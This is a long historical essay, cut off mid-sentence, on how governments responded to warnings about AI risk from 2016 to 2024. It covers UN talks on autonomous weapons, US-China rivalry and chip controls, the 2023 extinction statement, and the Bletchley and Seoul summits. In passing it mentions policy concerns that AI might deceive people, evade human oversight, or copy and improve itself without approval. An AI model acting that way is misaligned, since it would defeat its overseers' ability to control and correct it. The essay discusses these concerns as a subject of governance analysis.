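In 2016 the White House set up a subcommittee to follow progress in AI and began with two conferences, one on law and governance and one on AI for social good. According to the Future of Life Institute, many of the speakers wanted to put short-term concerns ahead of long-term ones.

In an interview with the magazine *Wired*, published on 12 October 2016, President Barack Obama said that machines were a "reasonably long way away" from deciding that human beings do not matter, as Crosbie reports. He said most people were worrying about whether a machine would take their job. He told his national security team "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world", as quoted in Futurism's *Obama*. He said they should worry about hostile states and other groups using AI to break into computer systems. One of his examples was an algorithm told to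 find the nuclear codes and launch some missiles.

Obama shifted the focus from a threat to humanity to one his officials already knew how to handle, foreign hackers attacking American computer systems. He described the work as not very different from the cybersecurity they were already doing. He did not call the broader warnings foolish, however, and by saying "yet" he left room to return to them.

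The same month, a committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy in the White House, published a report on AI. MIRI, a California institute that studies how to make superintelligence safe, quotes the main passage in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The committee described a future in which machines escape human understanding and leave people "extinct at worst". It noted that this was a long-standing subject of science fiction and that some influential industry leaders had recently drawn attention to it. It said many researchers expected helpful and safe machines instead, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

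The committee reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It could work on the safety, security and privacy problems of existing systems and fund longer-term research. This risk-based approach was sensible if measures against superintelligence could wait until the danger was closer, but some probably could not, because rival states can take decades to negotiate an agreement. Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who had signed the January 2015 letter, objected in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the officials were underestimating the technology. He thought this was why their recommendations on openness were so weak. He wanted transparency about the purpose and methods of every advanced AI system.

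### Why autonomous weapons reached the United Nations

Diplomats at the United Nations (UN) had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2013, so the researchers who wrote in July 2015 were joining an existing process. The discussions took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessively cruel or indiscriminate effects. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the treaty has separate protocols for different weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States that wanted rules on autonomous weapons could propose another protocol.

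Autonomous weapons were also an easier subject for diplomats than superintelligence. They fell under defence ministries and the existing laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and lawyers could ask whether a machine was able to do that. Campaigners such as Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch could ask for a treaty. Superintelligence did not exist, and if it came, it would probably come from companies that were also building search engines and digital assistants. No treaty covered such research, and nobody could say exactly what a ban should prohibit.

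The parties to the convention have not agreed on a ban. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In December 2021 the United States, Russia, India and Israel opposed a ban, and a review conference ended without agreement, according to Clubic's *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité*. Two years later the parties extended their talks to 2026. In October 2026, 163 states voted at the UN General Assembly for negotiations on rules. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. China abstained.

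The latest review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument, while 95 of the 128 parties supported a treaty. Magnus Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three the draft said only that states would "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions.

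Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that an expert group now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. After more than a decade, states have not yet agreed to start negotiating a treaty.

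### What the warnings about superintelligence lacked

The people who gave these warnings sold books and made headlines, and the president of the United States responded to the substance of their fears. Their authority on AI was uneven, though. Hawking was a physicist and Musk a businessman, and many of the leading AI researchers signed only the January letter, which did not claim that anyone was in danger.

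The first public warnings were mostly addressed to people who had no power over national policy, but the White House heard them anyway and decided that the problem could wait.

The lack of a concrete measure is more serious. Funding research does not require extraordinary powers, and "some regulatory oversight" could mean almost anything. Most of these warnings were incomplete securitizing moves by the Copenhagen School's definition, because the speakers claimed that survival was at stake without demanding a break with normal politics. Sears counted AI from 2014 as a macrosecuritization failure, but the warnings fit his definition poorly, since it requires someone to propose extraordinary action and states to fall short of it, and hardly anyone had proposed such action on superintelligence.

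Of the elements the warnings lacked, urgency probably mattered most, because its absence helps to explain why they proposed no specific measure. Hawking and his co-authors compared AI to aliens who were still decades away. With that much time and no known way to give a machine a safe goal, it was reasonable to ask for research first. If Musk had proposed an international licensing system in 2014, Obama could still have replied that the danger was a long way off.

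The campaign against autonomous weapons had the support of respected scientists, warned of a danger expected within years, and could propose a specific ban at a UN forum. These advantages kept diplomats discussing the subject for more than a decade, but the United States and Russia were developing such weapons and would not accept a binding limit on them.

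## AI becomes a contest between the United States and China, 2016 to 2022

In October 2016, White House officials decided that fears about superintelligence did not need immediate attention. Earlier that year, the Go-playing program AlphaGo had helped to convince Chinese officials that AI was urgent. They wanted it to strengthen their country, and showed no more concern than the Americans about human survival. Over the next six years, both governments came to treat AI as a field in which they should lead, while no state backed the warnings of Bostrom, Hawking and Musk.

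### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. Go originated in ancient China and has far more possible positions than chess, and many experts had expected such a win to take another ten years. In May 2017 a stronger version beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player ranked first in the world. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, who put the Chinese audience for the Lee Sedol match at more than 280 million, later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957 and led to a surge in science spending. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told The New York Times in 2017 that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on the country's politicians.

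People who feared superintelligence could take AlphaGo as a sign that machines might overtake humans sooner than expected, while Chinese officials seem to have noticed mainly that a Western company owned the program.

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released a national plan for AI, available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). By 2020 China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan, about $22 billion at the time. By 2025 it was to make major breakthroughs in theory and lead the world in some technologies. By 2030 it was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan.

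The council called AI "a new focus of international competition". It argued that developed countries were already adopting AI strategies to protect their national security, so China had to seize the initiative. It wanted civilian and military researchers to share their results, and it expected AI to help maintain social stability by detecting changes in the public's mood early. But most of the plan is industrial policy, and no enemy is named in it. The council also admitted that China lagged in basic theory, high-end chips and skilled people.

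The programme is meant to build national strength, but a short passage covers AI's dangers, including lost jobs, violations of privacy and challenges to international norms. Extinction is not among them. The council promised "safe, reliable, and controllable" development and wanted China to be able to assess and control the security of AI systems by 2025.

### Putin, Musk and Trump's executive order

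Six weeks later, on 1 September, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". People remembered that line, but he also said that AI brought threats that were hard to predict, that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly on it, and that Russia would share its knowledge with other countries. Russia itself was never a likely winner. In a January 2021 draft report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in Washington judged that only the United States and China had the money, talent and companies to lead.

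Musk answered on Twitter three days after Putin spoke. He thought competition between countries for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war, and added that an AI might start the war itself if it calculated that striking first gave the best chance of victory. In July he had told American governors that the danger was AI. Now he said the race between states was dangerous too, which was closer to the problem Sears would later describe. Musk did not say how rivals might agree to hold back, whereas any government could act on Putin's remark alone by trying to get ahead.

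President Donald Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI on 11 February 2019. He told federal agencies to give AI research priority in their budgets, open government data and computers to researchers, and train workers. The order described leadership in AI as vital to economic and national security, and called for keeping critical technology away from "strategic competitors" without naming China. Despite this security language, nearly all the measures belonged to normal politics, and the order provided no new money.

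### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress had set up the commission in the defence law of August 2018. Its charter required it to consider how the United States could "maintain a technological advantage" in AI (quoted in Klare, 2021, *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*), so Congress had decided the purpose of AI policy before the commissioners first met.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the fifteen-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Other members came from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, companies that sell computing to the government. The commission published an interim report in November 2019. Axios' *The unanswered questions in America's AI strategy* (2019) said that week that the big questions in American AI policy were mostly about China, such as whether to exclude some foreign students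 and whether technology companies should write software for the Pentagon.

The final report came out on 1 March 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work summed up its message: "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They argued that AI gives an advantage in any field to whoever uses it best, and that China was already a peer in many areas and meant to become the world leader within a decade. They warned that rivals would use AI for cyberattacks, disinformation and cheap armed drones, and that people would need AI of their own to react quickly enough to stop them. In their view, China's surveillance of its citizens also showed what kind of government would benefit if China set the rules. They concluded that the United States had to win.

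NSCAI's *Final Report* recommends a Technology Competitiveness Council led by the vice president, a new academy to train digital experts for the government, and easier immigration for skilled foreigners. It also calls for the armed forces to be ready to use AI widely by 2025, and for federal spending on non-military AI research to double each year until it reaches $32 billion in 2026. The commissioners worried especially about chips, because a single plant in Taiwan, 110 miles from China, made most of the world's most advanced ones. They asked for perhaps $35 billion to revive American manufacturing, a commitment to stay at least two generations ahead of China, and joint controls with allies on exports of chipmaking equipment.

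Klein reported in the South China Morning Post that they thought the United States could compete without ending joint research or all trade in technology.

This was a securitizing move, in which the commissioners presented the United States and democracy as under threat and set a deadline of about ten years. It was unusual because much of what they asked for was money, schools and visas, which legislatures argue about every year. The commissioners appealed to security to try to stop those arguments. Schmidt and Work wrote that this was no time for "abstract criticism of industrial policy or fears of deficit spending", and compared their request with the $10 billion that Congress committed to interstate highways in 1956.

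*National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, a critical article in The Nation, notes that the national media paid little attention to the commission's report, while senior officials of both parties read it closely because it confirmed what they already believed. In August 2022 Congress provided about $39 billion to subsidize chip factories, slightly more than the commission had asked for.

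The commission closed in October 2021, and Schmidt and its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, continued its work through a private organization, the Special Competitive Studies Project. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the technology industry, calls the transition "seamless" and argues that the race with China had by then grown from an occasional talking point into an institutional position. People who saw AI as a threat to humanity had no comparable official platform.

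### How the commission treated arms control and loss of control

The commissioners refused to support the ban on autonomous weapons that AI researchers had called for in 2015. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* gives their three reasons. States had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. Nobody could verify compliance, because inspectors would have to read the code inside other countries' weapons, which no military would allow. The commissioners also did not expect Russia or China to keep their promises, so a treaty would restrict only the countries that did.

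Baruch had wanted inspection and certain punishment in 1946 for much the same reason, and the Soviet violations of the Biological Weapons Convention suggest that the worry had some basis. But the commissioners did not apply this reasoning consistently. They urged Washington to declare that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons and to press Russia and China to do the same, while conceding that nobody could verify such promises. They argued that even an unverifiable pledge could help, because a government has less reason to automate its launch systems if it believes its rivals have not automated theirs. They never explained why the same could not be true of some limits on other autonomous weapons. Presumably an army has more to gain from drones that choose their own targets than a president has from automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

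The commission also proposed talks with China about how AI could turn a crisis into a war, research into ways of verifying future agreements, and common standards with allies. Some of these proposals came from arms control experts who, Klare reports, met the commission's representatives in November 2020 and warned that a battle run by machines on both sides could move too fast for anyone to stop it before nuclear weapons were used. The commission's report included all the experts' recommendations in some form. In October 2022 the Pentagon's review of nuclear policy committed the United States to keeping a human involved in every decision to use nuclear weapons.

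In September 2020 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI also tried to interest the commission in wider dangers with their submission, *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies*. They wrote that "Great power competition cannot be the sole focus" of American thinking about AI, and warned of arms races, "flash wars" and AI systems whose objectives do not match human goals. The last danger is close to what Bostrom feared, but they mention it only in part of a sentence about failures in power grids and nuclear command systems. They accepted that the United States should keep its commercial and military edge, and asked for "an expansive view of national security". The Future of Life Institute, which had helped to start the campaign on behalf of humanity, was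 now making its case in terms of national security.

The commissioners said little about losing control of AI in Bostrom's sense. In its January 2021 draft, NSCAI called breakthroughs towards human-like general AI "decades away and in no way guaranteed", and urged the United States not to shy away from pursuing them. In that passage the commissioners predicted an enormous effect on security but did not discuss whether people could control such a system. In the final report they did worry about unreliable AI, mainly because commanders would refuse to use it and Congress would refuse to pay for it. They were treating safety as a condition for adopting AI faster. These priorities were reasonable for commissioners who expected the United States to lose its lead to China within ten years and saw general AI as a matter for a later generation.

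### The chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted what China could buy to build advanced AI. Companies needed a licence to sell chips to China if the chips combined very high calculating speed with very fast links to other chips, as Nvidia's A100 and H100 did. Both features matter because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips. The rule also covered the machines and parts that Chinese factories needed to make advanced chips, and it barred Americans from helping those factories without a licence. Officials were to review most applications with a presumption of denial.

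The department gave military reasons, saying that China was using advanced chips to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to make faster military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. It did not say that AI might escape human control. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the broader aim three weeks earlier. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". This went further than the commission's target of two generations.

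Governments have long licensed exports of weapons and of goods with military uses, and during the Cold War Western countries jointly kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Congress had authorized such controls in 2018, and Biden declared no new emergency to impose these. The rule was routine in form, but its reach was unusual for two countries at peace that traded hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of goods a year. Earlier American controls had mostly singled out companies or military buyers. This one applied to all of China, including universities and commercial firms, on the ground that civilian chips could end up in military hands. It also stopped some foreign companies from selling China chips made with American technology. The main provisions took effect within two weeks, before the public comment period had ended.

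World trade rules forbid most export bans, with an exception for essential security. When China complained to the World Trade Organization that December, the United States replied that the organization had no authority to judge matters of national security. The clearest reason to call the controls an extraordinary measure is that the American government claimed a danger to the nation freed it from rules it would otherwise have had to follow, and would not let anyone else judge that claim. The United States has revised the controls several times since.

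The idea of using chips as a point of control came partly from people worried about AI itself. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces it to AI safety researchers, including Bostrom and the contributors to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. They were first interested in preventing anyone from misusing advanced AI, an interest that became a focus on China in 2021 and 2022. One of the commissioners, Jason Matheny, had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the Biden administration took its thinking partly from Schmidt's circle and from two think tanks, CSET and RAND, that received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also paid for much of the research on catastrophic AI risk.

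The October controls restricted China's access to advanced chips but left American companies free to build as fast as they liked. An agreement among all countries to limit how many advanced chips anyone could use for training would have restrained every developer. Someone who feared superintelligence could still support the controls in the hope that a wider lead would give American developers time to be careful, though the rule did not require them to use the time that way.

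### Did the talk of a race help to cause one?

Two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had warned in early 2018, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, that the language of a race was itself dangerous. They argued that even if no race was under way, it could make governments feel insecure and crowd out the slow, inclusive discussion that AI called for. It could also start a real race, in which developers would neglect safety and conflict might break out between rivals. A victory could concentrate power in very few hands. They wanted researchers and officials to present AI as a shared undertaking for the common good.

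Later critics say something like this happened. The AI Now Institute describes how American advocates used the race to win support for faster AI development and to resist regulation. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that companies and some AI safety groups invoke a "purported" arms race to justify weaker safety standards for military AI than engineers apply to other dangerous systems. Both researchers work at AI Now, so their paper does not independently confirm the institute's account. They also point out that American engineers developed the first formal methods for limiting nuclear risk during the arms race with the Soviet Union. Rivalry evidently does not have to lower safety standards, which makes it more important to know whether talk of a race lowers them.

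Schmidt and Work would answer that they were describing a contest China had already joined. The Chinese plan set a date for leading the world in AI and tied the technology to national defence. In its draft, the commission accuses Beijing of taking AI knowledge from abroad through espionage and of using AI to repress the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority. On this view, China would have done the same if Americans had never spoken of a race, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had mistaken an effect of the contest for its cause. They would add that a country that avoided the word "race" would only have prepared for one later than its rival.

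A historian could separate the two views by comparing what officials said about a rival with the rival's actual capabilities. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, though the United States was well ahead. If American spending on AI followed alarming claims about China that later proved false, the talk helped cause the spending. If the claims were accurate, the rivalry alone might explain it. The historian could also look for periods when leaders changed how they spoke while the military balance stayed the same, and see whether safety testing or diplomacy also changed.

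The evidence so far is mixed on whether the technology itself set off the competition. In favour of that view, China's effort seems to have begun with AlphaGo, a company's demonstration that involved no threat from Washington. But each government also used the other's ambitions to justify its own. The State Council cited the strategies of developed countries as a reason for its plan, and the American commission's draft cites the DigiChina translation of that plan as proof that China was determined to win.

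NSCAI reported that China had resisted formal strategic talks for nearly a decade, starting well before the rhetoric about an AI race. The commissioners also saw growing Chinese interest in discussing military AI in 2020, when that rhetoric was already widespread. Neither fact fits well with the idea that rhetoric was the main obstacle to dialogue.

The most useful evidence would be internal Chinese assessments from before and after October 2022. If officials in Beijing had already decided to build a domestic chip industry whatever the expense, the American controls responded to a race that was under way. If they did so because Washington had said it wanted the largest possible lead, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were at least partly right.

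## The extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, 2023

On 30 November 2022, eight weeks after the American chip controls, the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could write essays and computer code on request. It had 100 million users within two months, according to the UN secretary-general, António Guterres (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*). The warnings of 2014 had concerned a hypothetical machine, but ministers could now try an impressive one themselves. In March 2023 OpenAI released a much better model, GPT-4. Over the next eight months, heads of government began to repeat publicly the claim that AI might cause human extinction.

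### The pause letter and the one-sentence statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the companies did not agree to one quickly. Developers would use the time to write shared safety rules, overseen by independent auditors, and would have to make their systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters and legal liability for harm. More than 31,000 people signed, including Bengio, Russell and Musk.

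The open letter's call for a pause made the kind of demand that the warnings about superintelligence between 2014 and 2017 had lacked. Governments do not normally order companies to stop lawful research, and the signatories cited human cloning and eugenics among their precedents. They were less definite about the danger, asking in the same paragraph whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and whether machines should spread propaganda and take over fulfilling jobs. The institute soon explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to ban all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. No leading developer announced a pause, no government imposed one, and in July Musk launched his own AI company.

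On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the center wanted to show how many experts took them seriously. The New York Times counted more than 350 signatories in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Other signatories included Hinton, who had left Google that month so that he could speak freely, and several scientists at Chinese institutions, among them Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

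This time the signatories warned of the gravest possible danger, human extinction, but proposed no remedy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells still class the statement as a threat-based securitization of humanity, partly because it puts AI beside nuclear war, for which states have accepted exceptional measures. That seems generous, because a government could agree that reducing the risk of extinction was a global priority and then do whatever it had already planned. The vagueness probably also explains who signed, since a company chief who would never have accepted a six-month pause could sign a statement that required nothing of him.

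In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, came a little closer to a proposal, saying that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should make the same effort on AI. This was an optimistic reading of nuclear history, since Sears lists the attempts to control atomic energy internationally and to prohibit nuclear weapons as failures.

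### The Security Council debate

As president of the UN Security Council for July, Britain convened the council's first debate on AI on the 18th. Secretary-General António Guterres told the members that AI's creators had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He welcomed proposals for a new UN body to monitor and govern AI, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, as one model.

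The verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) also contains speeches by two invited experts. Yi Zeng said that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term, and that nobody had yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more cautious. He wanted governments to develop reliable tests of what AI systems can do, and warned against starting from "grand policy ideas" without good measurements to support them.

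China came closer than the United States to voicing the scientists' worry. Its ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that AI must not run away "like a wild horse" and that humankind must be able to press the pause button at critical moments. In the same speech he accused "certain developed countries" of obstructing other countries' technology in pursuit of hegemony, presumably a reference to the chip controls. The American delegate discussed disinformation, bias, cyberattacks and human rights, but did not mention extinction or loss of control.

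Mozambique's delegate thought states should negotiate a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. Brazil's delegate used the Copenhagen School's vocabulary, asking the council "not to overly securitize the topic". He pointed out that companies had developed AI mostly for civilian purposes and preferred to discuss it in the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat. Zeng had suggested that the council set up a working group, but the members had no resolution before them and the debate led to no joint action.

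### Leaders who repeated the warning

In her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the whole extinction statement to the European Parliament. She called for a global panel of experts on AI, modelled on the one that summarizes climate science for governments. She also urged Parliament to finish the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two years before the statement, and announced that European start-ups could train their models on the EU's supercomputers. Her offer of more computing power to developers suggests that she was not trying to take AI out of normal politics.

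Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted the same statement on 26 October, a week before he hosted a summit on AI safety. He said that in the most extreme case humanity could lose control of AI completely, but he told people not to lose sleep over it and promised that Britain would not rush to regulate. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he again paired the opportunities of "the greatest breakthrough of our own time" with a promise to keep people safe.

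In the opening of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), signed on 30 October, President Biden wrote of "promise and peril" and listed fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and risks to national security. The order did not mention extinction. Its most demanding rules applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any known model had used at the time. A company planning such a model had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the weights and what its safety tests found. Bostrom's old worry that AI could evade human control through deception appeared only as one of the dangerous abilities listed in a definition.

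Biden compelled the reports under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence (Mercatus Center). The law was strong, but the demand was fairly mild, because companies had to describe what they were doing but did not need permission to do it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that about 20 percent of their codings of the order concerned regulation and less than 2 percent militarization, compared with about 3 and 11 percent for a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

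### The Bletchley Declaration

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. About 150 politicians, executives, academics and campaigners attended. On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a declaration. According to Sears's theory, the agreement of these two countries mattered most because a macrosecuritization of AI needs the great powers.

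In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments were most worried about "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, whose abilities nobody fully understands. They feared that someone might misuse such a model, or that it might not do what people intend. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

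Washington and Beijing both agreed to the word "catastrophic" in the Bletchley declaration. It was a strong word for them to agree on, but it need not mean extinction. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the governments had agreed on a potentially catastrophic risk "to humanity", though the reporter added those two words. The declaration contains neither "humanity" nor "extinction", so the governments never named the human species as the referent object.

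The governments at Bletchley promised to identify the risks that concerned them all, build "risk-based policies" in their own countries, support an international network of safety research and meet again in 2024. They qualified most of this with phrases such as "as appropriate" and allowed for differences in national circumstances and law. They also asked for regulation that was "pro-innovation and proportionate". They said the companies building the most powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but no government promised to enforce it.

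The Bletchley Declaration sets no limits on what anyone may build and includes no inspections or penalties. The governments did not mention military AI or competition between states. Leaving out competition made it much easier for the United States and China to sign, because neither had to change how it treated the other. The United States had tightened its controls on chip exports to China two weeks earlier.

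China did not attend a smaller meeting on the second day, where ten countries, the European Union and ten companies backed a plan to test new models before and after release. In the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants spoke of tests for risks to national security, safety and society, and of cooperation among governments with "aligned interests". The companies were American or European and their own governments would oversee the tests, which may explain China's absence, although Australia and Singapore took part without having any leading developers. On testing, at least, the participants looked more like a group of friendly states than a coalition acting for all of humanity.

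The commitment to test was also weaker than the British hosts' summary suggested. *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reported that the participants had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next models before release, but in the testing statement itself, governments "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in the ability to test them.

### From a moratorium to test reports

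The pause letter had called for a halt, which did not happen. It had also called for governments to track powerful systems, which the American order did in part, and for independent audits strict enough to establish safety beyond a reasonable doubt. Britain and the United States instead created AI safety institutes, whose staff tested models that companies chose to share. (Britain renamed its institute in 2025.) Guterres, who had welcomed the idea of a monitoring agency, appointed an advisory body that autumn. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a report on the state of the science, led by Bengio, which was quite close to the panel von der Leyen had proposed.

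Some participants at the summit wanted stronger measures. According to the chair's summary, participants discussed turning voluntary commitments into law, testing models early in their training, and presuming some models dangerous until their developers proved them safe, but left these proposals for later summits.

Governments were managing a risk in Corry's sense, through company reports, tests and a scientific review, and companies could keep building models while officials read the results. Nothing agreed in 2023 gave a government the power to stop a company from training a model because it might endanger humanity. The 1946 American plan for atomic energy had proposed far more drastic measures.

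Governments had sensible reasons to start modestly. Officials could not tell whether a particular model was dangerous, and Clark was right that it is hard to enforce a limit on something nobody can measure. A testing institute might also have been the first step towards stricter rules. But governments had not decided what test result would justify stopping a project, or who would stop it.

### Chinese and Western scientists propose red lines

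A group of scientists from China and the West was working on that problem through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began near Oxford in October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The conveners included Bengio, Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang and Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist who, like Bengio, has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The group met again in Beijing in March 2024 and in Venice that September, and each meeting produced a joint statement.

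In Beijing, the scientists declared that unsafe AI might pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They proposed red lines for developers in every country. For example, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and none should help people design weapons of mass destruction. In Venice, they asked states to prepare together for AI emergencies.

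Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe the statements as a risk-based form of macrosecuritization, because the scientists named humanity as the thing in danger but wanted governments to handle AI without extraordinary measures. This description fits the statements' tone well but the red lines less well. To prevent any laboratory from building a self-improving system, states would have to monitor each other's laboratories, which goes far beyond the reporting rules for drugs or aircraft.

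The dialogues are good evidence that Chinese and Western experts could agree to speak for humanity when their governments could agree only on "catastrophic harm". They do not show that any of those governments accepted the argument. Like Bohr in 1944, the scientists had expertise and some access to officials but could not commit a state to anything.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Bengio's group had published an interim version of its scientific report a few days earlier. The experts agreed that people could misuse AI in many ways but disagreed about how likely people were to lose control of it, so officials who had hoped for a clear verdict on the extinction statement did not get one.

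Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China, each promised to publish the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. This was closer to a rule for when to stop than any earlier summit commitment. But the promise was voluntary, and each company chose its own threshold and judged for itself whether a model had crossed it, so a company that feared falling behind would have had a reason to judge leniently.

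In a statement, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks and mentioned models that might evade human oversight. The statement was more specific about the danger than the Bletchley declaration, but China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign it. The ten countries that had backed the testing plan at Bletchley, again with the European Union, agreed to cooperate through their safety institutes. The hosts of the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, made safety a much smaller part of the agenda.

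### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many researchers thought the leaders were worrying about the wrong thing. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes the editorial. Parliaments and regulators have limited time, so attention to superintelligence leaves less for problems such as software that wrongly refuses people welfare payments.

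Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They trace von der Leyen's speech back to the pause letter and the extinction statement. They also cite SB 1047, a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft. It would have required safety tests and made developers liable for catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Its critics complained that such bills shift lawmakers' attention from demonstrated dangers to speculative ones.

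Some critics also suspect the companies' motives. They argue that a firm that warns its product is dangerously powerful is also advertising that power to investors, and that rules for a hypothetical future machine may cost the firm less than rules for the one it sells today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) responds that the warnings may not have caused any rise in investment that followed them, and that more investment would not necessarily make anyone neglect present harms. But it accepts that executives could distract people from those harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

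The suspicion fits some events of 2023 better than others. The pause letter is hard to see as a marketing campaign, since it would have delayed the leading companies' work by six months, and its signatories wrote that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The outcome at Bletchley is harder for the defenders to explain, because executives who had signed the extinction statement left with voluntary tests and no new legal duties.

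In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three online experiments, with 10,800 participants, on whether the warnings distract ordinary people. The first, in February 2024, involved 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep differences in style from affecting the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they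 would matter.

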